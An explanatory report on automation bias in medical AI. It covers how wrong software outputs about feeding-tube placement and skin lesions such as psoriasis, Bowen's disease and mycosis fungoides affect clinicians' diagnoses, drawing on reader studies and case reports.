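A direct test would measure how often clinicians who would have stopped a feed allow it because the software labels the tube safe. The simplest version would record clinicians' decisions before and after they see the output, but this makes them read the X-ray first, which a busy night doctor might not do. A second group should therefore see the output from the start, and a third should read the same images without software, to show how often clinicians judge these tubes safe anyway.

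The researchers would have to plant wrong outputs, because natural errors are too rare. At the rates in the earlier example of 1,000 tubes, a clinician would read about 250 X-rays for each misplaced tube that the software labelled safe. But if the researchers planted many errors, participants would soon learn to distrust the software. A better design would show each clinician a long run of correct outputs and then one wrong "safe" label.

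Because each person would see only one such label, the experiment would need many people. Suppose clinicians without software pass 4% of tubes in the lung as safe, as the Glasgow doctors did, and a wrong label doubles that to 8%. An experiment would need about 550 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate for tubes in the oesophagus rose from 15% to 30%, about 120 per group would be enough. The two sets of results should be kept separate, because a finding about tubes in the oesophagus would be weak evidence about the rarer and more dangerous ones in the lung.

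The test should also record whether participants opened the full image and how long they looked at it. Participants should preferably have other work to do at the same time, because that is when complacency is most likely. Researchers could not put false labels on real patients' X-rays, so they would have to run the test as a simulation. A hospital that already uses such software could add evidence from real cases by having doctors record a decision before they see the output, then reviewing every case in which they changed that decision.

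## Why psoriasis and skin cancer are confused by clinicians and by software

A red, scaly patch of skin is hard to identify by eye because several diseases can cause one. In psoriasis, an overactive immune response makes skin cells multiply too fast. The outer layer of skin, the epidermis, thickens and sheds scale, and widened blood vessels underneath turn the patch red. Some skin cancers also thicken the epidermis or inflame the skin around them, so they can look much like psoriasis.

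### Three cancers that resemble psoriasis

| Disease | What it is | Typical signs | What a biopsy shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | Chronic inflammation | Several patches, often on both elbows, both knees or the scalp | Thickened, inflamed epidermis without cancer cells |
| Bowen's disease | Squamous cell carcinoma confined to the epidermis | One slowly growing, irregular patch with scale or crust, often on sun-exposed skin | Abnormal cells through the full thickness of the epidermis, none below it |
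| Superficial basal cell carcinoma | A thin form of the most common skin cancer | One slowly growing patch, often on the upper trunk, sometimes with a rolled edge | Clusters of tumour cells growing down from the epidermis |
| Mycosis fungoides | A lymphoma (cancer of white blood cells) in the skin | Itchy patches that persist for years, often on skin that clothing covers | Abnormal white blood cells in the epidermis, sometimes too few to recognise |

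The rest of the patient's skin often gives the best clue. Patient Care Online's *Squamous Cell Carcinoma In Situ (Bowen Disease)* says a single bright red, scaly patch should suggest Bowen's disease or superficial basal cell carcinoma if the patient has no history of psoriasis or a similar disease. MDedge describes these cancers as a "fixed rash" that, unlike psoriasis or eczema, stays in the same place year after year.

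Neither clue is certain. *Challenging Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma* describes a woman in her sixties who had many scaly patches on her trunk and both legs. A person with psoriasis can also develop a cancer that looks like another patch of it. Nanda and Thuraisingam (2024), in *Management of a large basal cell carcinoma masquerading as psoriasis*, report on a 60-year-old woman with a history of psoriasis, whose dermatologist treated a plaque on her scalp as psoriasis too. Steroid and vitamin D treatments failed for several years. The plaque had been growing for ten years by the time a lump appeared in it and a biopsy revealed basal cell carcinoma. It measured 75 by 55 mm, and surgeons needed five operations over nearly two years to remove it. A biopsy easily distinguishes the two diseases, according to Nanda and Thuraisingam, and the failed treatment was a reason to do one much earlier.

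Nambudiri (2026) notes in *Squamous Cell Carcinoma in Situ* that doctors often suspect Bowen's disease for the same reason, when a rash they have treated as psoriasis or eczema doesn't improve. It is unclear how often doctors mistake Bowen's disease for psoriasis. *Clinical and histopathological characteristics, diagnosis and treatment, and comorbidities of Bowen's disease* reports that, in a series of 50 patients, doctors had correctly diagnosed 54% from appearance. Most of the wrong diagnoses were other growths, one was eczema and none was psoriasis. But 94% of these patients had surgery, and the series would not have included anyone still using a steroid cream for supposed psoriasis.

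The harm from a delay with Bowen's disease is also hard to measure. *Squamous Cell Carcinoma In Situ—The Importance of Early Diagnosis* puts the risk that it becomes invasive at 3% to 5%, whereas Nambudiri gives about 11% after five years. The higher figure comes from a Dutch study of later invasive cancers in people who had had Bowen's disease, and some of those cancers may have been elsewhere on the body.

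A dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin, can make the diagnosis easier. *Dermatoscopy aids in the diagnosis of the solitary red scaly patch* (2008) compares 100 patches of psoriasis with 50 of Bowen's disease and 150 superficial basal cell carcinomas. Bowen's disease had clusters of coiled vessels and thick scale, while the basal cell carcinomas had scattered, often branching vessels, some on a milky-pink background. Psoriasis had red dots, spread evenly, on a light-red background, and a patch with all three signs had a 99% probability of being psoriasis. That probability would be different in general practice, because two-thirds of the patches in this sample were cancers and none was eczema or a fungal infection. The researchers also didn't test whether two observers would see the same signs in the same patch.

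### When a biopsy misses the lymphoma

Mycosis fungoides, which is not a fungal disease, is the hardest of these cancers to confirm. *Cytokine-pathway blockers worsen mycosis fungoides masquerading as psoriasis* (Blanchard, Bisig and colleagues, 2024) describes a 77-year-old woman whose disease was mistaken for psoriasis for five years. Her doctors had good reason for the diagnosis, because two biopsies had indicated psoriasis and the inflammatory signals in her skin were consistent with it. Her condition worsened on three drugs that block parts of the immune response, until most of her skin was inflamed.

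Lymphoma specialists then found abnormal white blood cells in a new biopsy. They re-examined her three earlier biopsies and found the same clone, cells descended from a single abnormal cell, in all of them. Light therapy and a drug related to vitamin A cleared her skin within three months. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that the psoriasis drugs accelerated the lymphoma but acknowledge they can't establish this from her case.

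Fahmy, Schreidah and colleagues (2023), in *Mycosis fungoides diagnosed after exposure to risankizumab for psoriasis*, raise similar concerns about another of these drugs. A lymphoma found after a patient starts such a drug may have been present beforehand and misdiagnosed as psoriasis. Beyzaee, Jahantigh and colleagues (2023), in *Mycosis fungoides with Psoriasiform plaques*, describe a patient who had psoriasis-like plaques for 12 years before a biopsy revealed mycosis fungoides.

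A biopsy that shows psoriasis is therefore weaker evidence against mycosis fungoides than against Bowen's disease or basal cell carcinoma. It is weaker still if the patient has been using a steroid cream, because a cream prescribed for the wrong disease can conceal the lymphoma. *Contralateral Cutaneous T-cell Lymphoma as a Mimicker of Multi-decade Atopic Dermatitis* reports that steroid creams can temporarily improve the skin and, when used close to the time of a biopsy, can hide the white blood cells that a pathologist needs to see.

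### When inflammation looks like cancer

Clinicians also make the reverse error. Kuchimanchi, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Case report*, describe three women with a thick, scaly form of lichen planus, another inflammatory disease, who were first diagnosed with squamous cell carcinoma. This misdiagnosis often leads to needless drug treatment or surgery. Biopsies can also mislead. Kubicki, Hansen and MacFarlane (2023), in *Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Mimickers*, describe seven women whose lower-leg biopsies had come back as squamous cell carcinoma. Kubicki and colleagues recognised a different condition that looks like this cancer under the microscope, and deferred surgery in all seven.

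If a doctor mistakes psoriasis for cancer, the usual result is an unnecessary biopsy, which is minor compared with a missed cancer. But software that triggers many such biopsies could do considerable harm in total. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a melanoma program set to catch 95% of melanomas. Among 603 lesions, it caught 92 of the 95 melanomas and also flagged about 318 of the other 508 lesions. Biopsying every flagged lesion would have meant more than three unnecessary biopsies for each melanoma found.

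Case reports can't show how often either error happens, because doctors write up the unusual cases and rarely the ordinary ones.

### Percentages over a fixed list

An image classifier for skin lesions calculates a score for each diagnosis on its list. It then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

*probability of a diagnosis = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all listed diagnoses*

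Here *e* is about 2.718. Suppose the list has three diagnoses, including benign keratosis, a harmless scaly growth, and a photograph of psoriasis gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. The last column shows the result if the list also included psoriasis, with a score of 3.

| Diagnosis | Score | e^score | Probability | Probability with psoriasis listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign keratosis | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 23.7% |
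| Bowen's disease | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Psoriasis | 3 | 20.09 | – | 64.4% |

The first set of probabilities adds up to 100% even though the correct diagnosis is missing. "66.5%" means only that benign keratosis scored higher than the two alternatives. The percentages depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same percentages as 2, 1 and 0. An image that resembles nothing on the list can therefore still get a confident-looking answer.

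An app that displays only the most probable diagnosis would label this patch "benign", although the two cancers have a combined probability of 33.5%. Its developer could make it warn whenever that combined probability exceeds, say, 10%. The app would then miss fewer cancers but flag more harmless patches, including this one.

HAM10000, a public image collection that many developers use for training, has seven classes: moles, melanoma, benign keratosis, basal cell carcinoma, dermatofibroma (a harmless firm lump), blood-vessel lesions, and a combined class for Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of sun damage). A program trained only on these classes cannot output "psoriasis" or "mycosis fungoides", however clear the photograph is. In the invented case of the patch on the shin, an app trained this way would have given its false confirmation without being able to recognise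 psoriasis.

### Longer lists and free text

Some newer classifiers cover inflammatory diseases as well as growths. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained PanDerm on more than two million skin images from 11 institutions. They adapted it to a range of tasks, including sorting photographs into 74 conditions. In an experiment with 128 conditions, PanDerm improved the diagnoses of healthcare workers who weren't dermatologists by 16.5%.

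A longer list makes psoriasis a possible answer, but an average over dozens of conditions doesn't show how often PanDerm mistakes Bowen's disease for psoriasis. In the 74-condition test, Yan and colleagues used a measure that gives more weight to conditions with more images, so a program could score well while missing most cases of a disease as rare as mycosis fungoides. The probabilities still cover only the listed conditions, so the problem in the worked example remains for any disease outside the 74.

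Large language models that accept images have no such list. They can name any disease that appeared in their training data, and a clinician can tell them that a steroid cream has failed. But if a model writes that psoriasis is "80% likely", that number is generated as text and may not come from a calculation over the possible diagnoses. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models diagnosed about as accurately as dermatologists. As with PanDerm, overall accuracy is little guide to how well the models distinguish psoriasis from its mimics.

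### What the photographs leave out

Developers usually test their programs on tidy images. In an editorial, *Man, Machine, or Both?*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that experiments with clinicians also use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed, whereas in a clinic the lighting is imperfect and nobody has chosen the lesion. Their review describes a 2019 international challenge in which the best program's balanced accuracy (its average detection rate across the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety of clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from the training images were especially difficult.

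The way training images are selected probably causes a particular problem with psoriasis. Doctors rarely biopsy a typical case, so a collection that requires biopsy confirmation will contain few typical cases. Most of the red, scaly patches in such a collection would be cancers or cases puzzling enough to need a biopsy.

A photograph of one patch also lacks most of what a dermatologist uses to recognise psoriasis. In the clinic, they can feel how thick the patch is, check the scalp and nails, and ask which treatments have failed. Cino and colleagues added patients' age, sex and lesion site to the output of their image classifiers, but accuracy hardly improved because the image scores outweighed these details. They might not have helped much with psoriasis anyway, since similar patches elsewhere on the body, or a response to earlier treatment, would be more informative.

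On dark skin, psoriasis often looks purple, brown or grey, so advice to look for a "bright red" patch is less useful, and so is a dermatoscope sign that depends on a light-red background. Software developers have had few images of dark skin to help them correct for this. Public image collections overrepresent light skin, and 96% of the participants in the melanoma study with 603 lesions were White. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care in 2024, it warned that data on the device's sensitivity in darker skin were limited.

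The review by Pham and colleagues cites a test on a more diverse set of images, in which programs did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on suitable images narrowed the gap. Doctors also tend to diagnose more accurately on the skin tones they know best.

*Psoriasiform mycosis fungoides–cutaneous T-cell lymphoma in an African American* describes a 45-year-old man with scaly plaques of varying colour. After an inconclusive biopsy, a dermatologist diagnosed psoriasis from the plaques' appearance. The man took three psoriasis drugs in turn without improvement. His case alone can't show whether skin tone contributed to the lymphoma being misdiagnosed. But if a doctor has seen few examples on dark skin and a program was trained on few, they are more likely to be wrong about the same patients.

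### Lesions that experts and software both got wrong

Cino and colleagues looked for images that are difficult for both software and experts. They trained five neural networks on a public collection of about 25,000 dermatoscope images in eight classes, and tested each image on networks that had not been trained on it. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, all five would have misclassified no more than about three of the same images.

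Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 easy ones, which every network had classified correctly. The researchers left out images that the dermatologists found too poor to judge or that had no usable majority diagnosis. The majority diagnosis was correct for 45 of the remaining 152 difficult images (29.6%) and 49 of the remaining 74 easy ones (66.2%). On the difficult images, the majority recognised 31 of 58 melanomas and none of the 14 basal cell carcinomas.

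This contrast is larger than a clinician would see between ordinary images, because the comparison group contained only lesions that all five networks got right. The cause is also uncertain. Cino and colleagues blame image quality in their abstract, but they had already removed the images that the dermatologists flagged as poor, so obvious blur can't explain the 29.6%. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of it either. The researchers could trace the label's source for 254 of the 823 difficult images, and biopsies had confirmed 245 of those labels.

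The dermatologists and the networks misdiagnosed the same images, but their diagnoses may have differed. A program that called a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma might have warned a dermatologist who called it a mole. If the program displays only "benign" or "malignant", though, it will give the same answer as the dermatologist whenever both are wrong.

When a clinician and a program tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right. Suppose they each classify the same 1,000 lesions as benign or malignant. Each is right on 95% of the 800 easy lesions and 30% of the 200 hard ones, and within each group their errors are independent.

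| Lesions | Number | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 722 | 2 |
| Hard | 200 | 18 | 98 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 100 |

The clinician and the software are each right 82% of the time alone. When they agree, they are right 88% of the time (740 of 840 lesions). If their errors had been independent across all 1,000 lesions, they would have been right 95% of the time when they agreed. On the hard lesions, they are right in only 18 of the 116 cases where they agree, so a clinician who knew that a lesion was hard should take agreement as a sign that both are probably wrong.

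The study's eight classes did not include psoriasis, so it doesn't measure how often experts and software confuse psoriasis with cancer. The reasoning still applies to a patch of Bowen's disease that looks like psoriasis, because the practitioner's diagnosis and the program's output are based on the same misleading surface. The five networks' shared errors suggest that a second program trained on the same images would add little. Other dermatologists may be more useful, since the six agreed with one another less on the difficult images (kappa 0.28) than on the easy ones (0.46). Their disagreement would give some warning that a lesion was hard to diagnose, but a practitioner working alone with an app would not get that warning.

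## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong advice on skin lesions

Researchers have measured the effect of wrong advice on skin diagnosis in two ways. Some altered the software's output to favour a wrong diagnosis. Others left the output unchanged and separately analysed the lesions that the software misclassified. The two methods can give widely different estimates of harm, because the software's own errors tend to involve lesions that also confuse clinicians, whereas an altered output can be wrong about an easy lesion.

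### Four forms of advice

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their colleagues tested advice from software that was working normally before they altered any outputs. Their 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Each participant diagnosed batches of 28 dermatoscope images, first alone and then with advice. Every batch contained four images from each of the seven classes in HAM10000, the dataset on which the researchers had trained their neural network.

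The advice took one of four forms:

1. The network's percentage for each of the seven diagnoses
2. A single percentage for how likely the lesion was to be malignant
3. Similar images with known diagnoses
4. The share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis

Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's percentage for each of the seven diagnoses, and the earlier readers' votes also improved it. The malignancy percentage and the similar images did not. Nobody can tell from a single malignancy percentage which of seven diagnoses is right, though Tschandl and colleagues think it may suit a simpler decision, such as whether to do a biopsy. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images and 4.6 seconds on the seven percentages, and they opened fewer of the images as they went on.

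The network alone would be right about 78% of the time on batches with equal numbers of each diagnosis. The average participant who saw its percentages therefore did about as well as someone who accepted every answer it gave.

The least experienced participants gained the most. They changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, while the experts changed 14.7%. Tschandl and colleagues also estimated confidence from speed, counting an answer as confident if it came faster than that participant's average. The experts gained 13.4 percentage points on lesions where they were unsure, but nothing where they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the software or not use it at all. This advice is based on only 15 experts, and a fast answer may reflect an easy image as much as the participant's confidence.

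Participants treated missing a cancer as more serious than raising a false alarm. Without being told to, they tended to switch between a benign and a malignant diagnosis when the network's probability of malignancy was below 25%, rather than at 50%. A small mistaken probability of cancer could therefore lead to a needless biopsy, while a false reassurance would have to be fairly strong to change their minds.

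### When the percentages favoured a wrong diagnosis

Next, Tschandl and colleagues recruited 155 participants for a test in which each set contained seven lesions with the network's normal percentages, two with altered percentages and eight that patients had photographed themselves. For the altered cases, the researchers chose lesions that the network had diagnosed correctly and rearranged the percentages so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first.

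Normal percentages raised the median participant's accuracy by 9.5 points, and altered ones lowered it by 6.3 points. If software worked normally on two-thirds of lesions and failed in this way on the rest, accuracy would still rise by an average of about 4 points, though this estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages. An evaluation that reported only overall accuracy could therefore miss a serious fault.

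Such faults can also arise without tampering. The same network's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 53.9% when it was tested on patients' own photographs, which included types of lesion absent from its training images.

Experiments with random errors may also underestimate the harm from real ones. If the participants would have been right about 64% of the time alone, as in the first test, a loss of 6.3 points means that they gave up roughly one right answer in ten. In the melanoma experiment that Wies and colleagues reanalysed, physicians gave up 44% of their right answers when the software disagreed. A randomly chosen diagnosis is often implausible, and few dermatologists would believe that an ordinary mole is a blood-vessel lesion, whatever percentage the software showed. The melanoma software's errors were real, probably made on moles that looked like melanomas or the reverse, and physicians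 had only two diagnoses to choose from.

The altered percentages misled participants at every level of experience. Tschandl and colleagues chart the loss of accuracy for each experience group but don't give the numbers or break the loss down by confidence. Only 14 participants had more than ten years' experience, too few to establish whether experts lost less accuracy than beginners.

The experts' behaviour with normal advice suggests why they were misled. When the network disagreed with them, experts changed 54% of the diagnoses they were unsure about and 30% of those they were confident in. Participants in general were more likely to change their diagnosis when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher percentage than it gave theirs. They usually kept a diagnosis that conflicted with the network's only if the network ranked it second or third. Rearranging the percentages could give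 a wrong diagnosis a large lead and push the right one far down the list, and the display looked the same as when the network was right.

Tschandl and colleagues argue that clinicians must trust the software to benefit from its good advice, but that this trust also exposes them to its bad advice. In a blog post about the experiment, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler call the result "a bit scary". An expert who ignored the software whenever she felt confident would avoid some of the harm. But she would still consult it on lesions she was unsure about, where good advice could help her most and she would have the least basis for rejecting bad advice.

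### Rashes and a skin lymphoma

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested advice on diseases that mostly look like inflammation. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, plus some trainees and other doctors. The physicians saw photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 diseases. Eight diseases made up most of the set, including atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), secondary syphilis and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (the group of skin cancers that includes mycosis fungoides).

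For each photograph, physicians typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. If the software suggested a diagnosis they had not listed, they could reject it, add it to the list or make it their leading diagnosis. They then saw the correct answer. The researchers told them that the software was imperfect but not how accurate it was.

Half of the physicians received suggestions from a real neural network that was right on 47% of the images. The others received the same network's suggestions after the researchers had corrected enough errors to raise the accuracy to 84%. The table shows how often physicians diagnosed the eight main diseases correctly with the real network's suggestions.

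| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, without software | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, with software | 36% | 22% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, without software | 37% | 17% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, with software | 60% | 47% |

Accuracy was low partly because physicians had one photograph, no medical history and no set list of answers. Primary-care physicians using the improved software were 4 percentage points more accurate in their leading diagnosis than dermatologists working alone.

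Wrong suggestions did little measurable harm. On images where the software was wrong, the share of correct leading diagnoses fell by 1.2 percentage points among both dermatologists and primary-care physicians, which could be due to chance. If physicians were as accurate on these images as on the others, dermatologists lost about 4% of their correct leading diagnoses, and primary-care physicians, who were right less often to begin with, lost about 9%. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists adopted the wrong suggestion as their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians in 14%. These changes don't count as harmful switches because they replaced one error with another.

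Several features of the experiment made harmful switches less likely. Physicians could add a suggestion to their list without abandoning their first choice. They also saw the correct answer after each image, which taught them how far to trust the software. And because a suggestion appeared only if it was missing from the physician's list, nobody saw the software confirm a wrong diagnosis or move a plausible wrong diagnosis from second place to first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about false confirmation, and it leaves out some of the wrong suggestions most likely to persuade physicians.

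Physicians did respond to the software's record. On the 236 images where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their list in 47% of cases when the suggestion came from the more accurate version and in 40% when it came from the other. The figures for primary-care physicians were 61% and 54%. Since the suggestions were identical, the difference probably came from what physicians had seen the software do on other images. Trusting more accurate software more is usually sensible, but physicians will be less likely to reject its rare errors than the same errors from poor software.

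The order of the buttons also affected decisions. When the researchers moved the button for replacing the leading diagnosis from the top to the bottom, physicians used it 9 percentage points less often. Their accuracy fell too, because the suggestions in this experiment were often better than the physicians' own first choices. The same layout could protect patients if the software were less reliable.

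When patients had the lymphoma, dermatologists working alone named it as their leading diagnosis in 18% of readings. This rose to 26% with the real network and 31% with the improved one. They almost never named it when the patient had something else.

### A wider gap on dark skin

Before they saw any advice, both dermatologists and primary-care physicians were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Dermatologists chose the right leading diagnosis 5 percentage points less often, and primary-care physicians 3 points less often. For the lymphoma, the dermatologists' gap was 10 points, and they said they would biopsy it less often on dark skin.

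The real network was about equally accurate on the eight main diseases for dark skin (58%) and light skin (56%). Its suggestions still widened the gap among primary-care physicians by another 5 points, because the advice helped them more when the patient had light skin. The gap did not clearly widen among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians may not know which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, and so struggle to judge a suggestion.

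### Explanations that raised trust but not accuracy

If clinicians follow wrong advice because they can't see the reasons for it, explanations might help. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tested this idea in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), which reports the experiment that Wies and colleagues later reanalysed. The software searched each image for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the lesion's edge, and diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features. It could name these features and outline them on the image.

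The 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions in three rounds, first alone, then with the software's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% in the first round, 72.3% in the second and 73.2% in the third. The last increase was small enough to be due to chance. But from the second round to the third, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the software by about 18%.

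Greater confidence without greater accuracy isn't necessarily harmful, since the clinicians may have been too unsure before. More worryingly, they agreed with the software's wrong diagnoses 67.9% of the time when it explained them and 63.0% when it did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so explanations may have made wrong advice more persuasive, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Both rates also include clinicians who would have made the same error alone.

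The software indicated how certain each diagnosis was alongside its explanations, but clinicians trusted uncertain diagnoses as much as certain ones (average scores of 6.96 and 6.95). Their trust depended far more on whether the software's diagnosis matched their own. Across the two rounds with software, trust averaged 7.55 when the diagnoses matched and 4.80 when they did not. Clinicians who judge software mainly by this match will trust it most when it repeats their own diagnosis, even if that diagnosis is wrong.

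Experience also made some difference. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermatoscopy gained more from the explanations. Those who rarely used a dermatoscope were most accurate when the software gave a diagnosis without an explanation, perhaps because they were less able to judge whether the features it named were there.

### The dispute over averages

Rosenbacke and colleagues criticised this experiment, objecting that average accuracy does not show what happens when clinician and software agree or disagree. In their reply, Wies and colleagues, who had worked on the experiment, gave separate counts for the 15 physicians who had been more accurate alone than the software, and for 20 of the least accurate. The percentages below are calculated from those counts and compare the physicians working alone with the same physicians using the explained software.

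| Physicians | Right alone | Right with software | Accepted a right correction | Gave up a right answer in a false conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 109 | 66% | 73% | 199 of 359 (55%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |
| Best 15 | 87% | 81% | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Weakest 20 | 47% | 64% | 52 of 104 (50%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |

Rosenbacke and colleagues were right that the best clinicians lost accuracy, and Wies and colleagues accept this. The best physicians followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice, and they made few errors for the software to correct. Because physicians were grouped by their unaided scores, part of the best group's loss and part of the weakest group's gain may be due to chance. The weakest physicians gave up a smaller share of their right answers, but with only 24 such cases this could also be chance.

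Rosenbacke and colleagues had argued that the software helped to "stamp out" the weakest physicians' true conflict errors (overriding correct software). Wies and colleagues point out that these physicians still made this error in half of the cases where they could have, slightly more than the 45% among all physicians. Their reply is convincing on this point, because a count of errors means little without the number of opportunities to make them.

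Wies and colleagues also credit the explanations with preventing 10 true conflict errors. Out of 359 opportunities in each condition, physicians made 170 of these errors when they saw only the diagnosis and 160 when they also saw the explanation. Such a small difference could easily be due to practice, because the version with explanations always came last.

Rosenbacke and colleagues show that software can raise clinicians' average performance while making some of them worse. Chanda and colleagues found that explanations can increase trust without a detectable gain in accuracy. Neither group shows that explanations caused the best physicians' losses, because those losses were measured against working without software.

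A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a gain. Researchers tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Adding explanations to the software's diagnosis raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, or less than half an image per dermatologist. Dermatologists also fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the software. The researchers interpret this as greater mental effort, and it suggests that disagreement makes dermatologists look again.

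### Pooled results

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations. According to Pham and colleagues, software improved both sensitivity and specificity across groups of clinicians, especially among non-dermatologists. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) covered 53 studies. Eleven tested whether software changed clinicians' diagnoses or treatment decisions, and nine of those found that overall diagnostic performance improved.

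The average benefit is therefore well supported, at least for clinicians looking at images. But as with the breathing tubes, an average doesn't show how many right answers clinicians abandoned.

Yan and colleagues conducted three reader studies with PanDerm. In one, PanDerm outperformed clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma from images taken over time. In another, its advice improved clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin cancer from dermatoscope images by 11%. In the third, non-dermatologists improved by 16.5% across 128 conditions. Each figure is an average over all cases, including those that PanDerm got wrong.

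### Results from clinics

Fewer studies have been done in clinics, and most of the available figures describe the software more than the clinicians using it. Pham and colleagues describe a test at eight German university hospitals in which a program detected more melanomas than dermatologists did but also raised more false alarms. In a trial at 36 Swedish primary-care centres, an app distinguished well between melanomas and harmless lesions in routine use. In the study of 603 lesions, dermatologists were better at telling melanomas from other lesions after seeing the program's scores. Pham and colleagues conclude that researchers still need randomised trials to measure the effects on patients' treatment and safety.

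In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), dermatologists in clinic assessed 61 lesions that also had a laboratory diagnosis, six of them melanomas. Three programs each wrongly flagged between 20 and 33 of the other 55 lesions. The dermatologists considered 4 of those 55 suspicious before seeing the programs' scores and 7 afterwards. They recognised five of the six melanomas both times.

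The scores thus added three false alarms and no further melanoma detections. The dermatologists, most of whom had less than two years' experience, rejected the great majority of the false alarms. That is reassuring about needless biopsies, but six melanomas are far too few to measure how often a false "benign" result would lead a dermatologist to drop a correct suspicion.

Tschandl and colleagues found a benefit when 11 physicians reconsidered lesions from their own patients. The physicians saw the images and the network's percentages, but did not know that the patients were their own. In 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, they switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it. These changes came too late to affect treatment, and the physicians might have decided differently with the patient in front of them.

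Newer reviews concentrate on prospective studies, which collect cases as they arise. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) limits its main analysis to these studies and includes dermatologists assisted by software as a separate group. It covers only pigmented lesions, so it doesn't apply to a red, scaly patch.

### Psoriasis was almost absent

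None of these experiments directly tested whether wrong advice leads clinicians to confuse skin cancer with psoriasis. The seven classes that Tschandl and colleagues used did not include psoriasis, and Chanda and colleagues included only melanomas and moles. Of the 53 studies in the 2024 review, 43 compared skin tumours only with one another. The PanDerm average covers 128 conditions and is not specific to this decision.

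The nearest result is from Tschandl and colleagues, who found that the network's percentages raised accuracy by 31.5 points for the class that combines Bowen's disease with actinic keratosis, more than for any other class. But these lesions were pigmented and the alternative diagnoses were other growths, whereas a doctor who sees a red, scaly patch may not consider a growth at all.

Groh and colleagues came closer to the right kind of disease by including 48 images of skin lymphoma, but only 2 of their 364 images showed psoriasis. Their network had no class for psoriasis either. When it chose "other", the researchers substituted a random disease from the less common ones in the set, so psoriasis could have appeared as a suggestion only by chance.

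The rates from melanoma experiments can't fill this gap. Physicians who gave up a right answer in those experiments were choosing between melanoma and mole, so they already knew that cancer was possible. A practitioner who sees a scaly patch may not have considered cancer at all, in which case a false "psoriasis" would confirm his error. He can also inspect the patient's elbows and scalp, or see whether a steroid cream works. Either might protect him from wrong advice, but the melanoma experiments didn't measure this.

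The most important decision about such a patch is whether to biopsy it. Groh and colleagues asked physicians about a biopsy only before they saw the software's suggestion, so the answers can't show whether wrong advice would have changed their minds.

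## What helps clinicians catch a wrong output

A practitioner who checks a patient's elbows and scalp before accepting the label "psoriasis" uses evidence the software didn't have. Whether clinicians make such checks depends on what they know, how much time they have and how much work the check takes. Researchers have also tried to help clinicians catch errors with training, explanations and software that withholds doubtful answers. Their results appear to conflict. In one experiment, the least experienced clinicians were wrong in 80% of the cases where they got bad advice. In another, the rate of automation bias was 7%.

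### Where the 80% and the 7% come from

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups chose the right category about 80% of the time.

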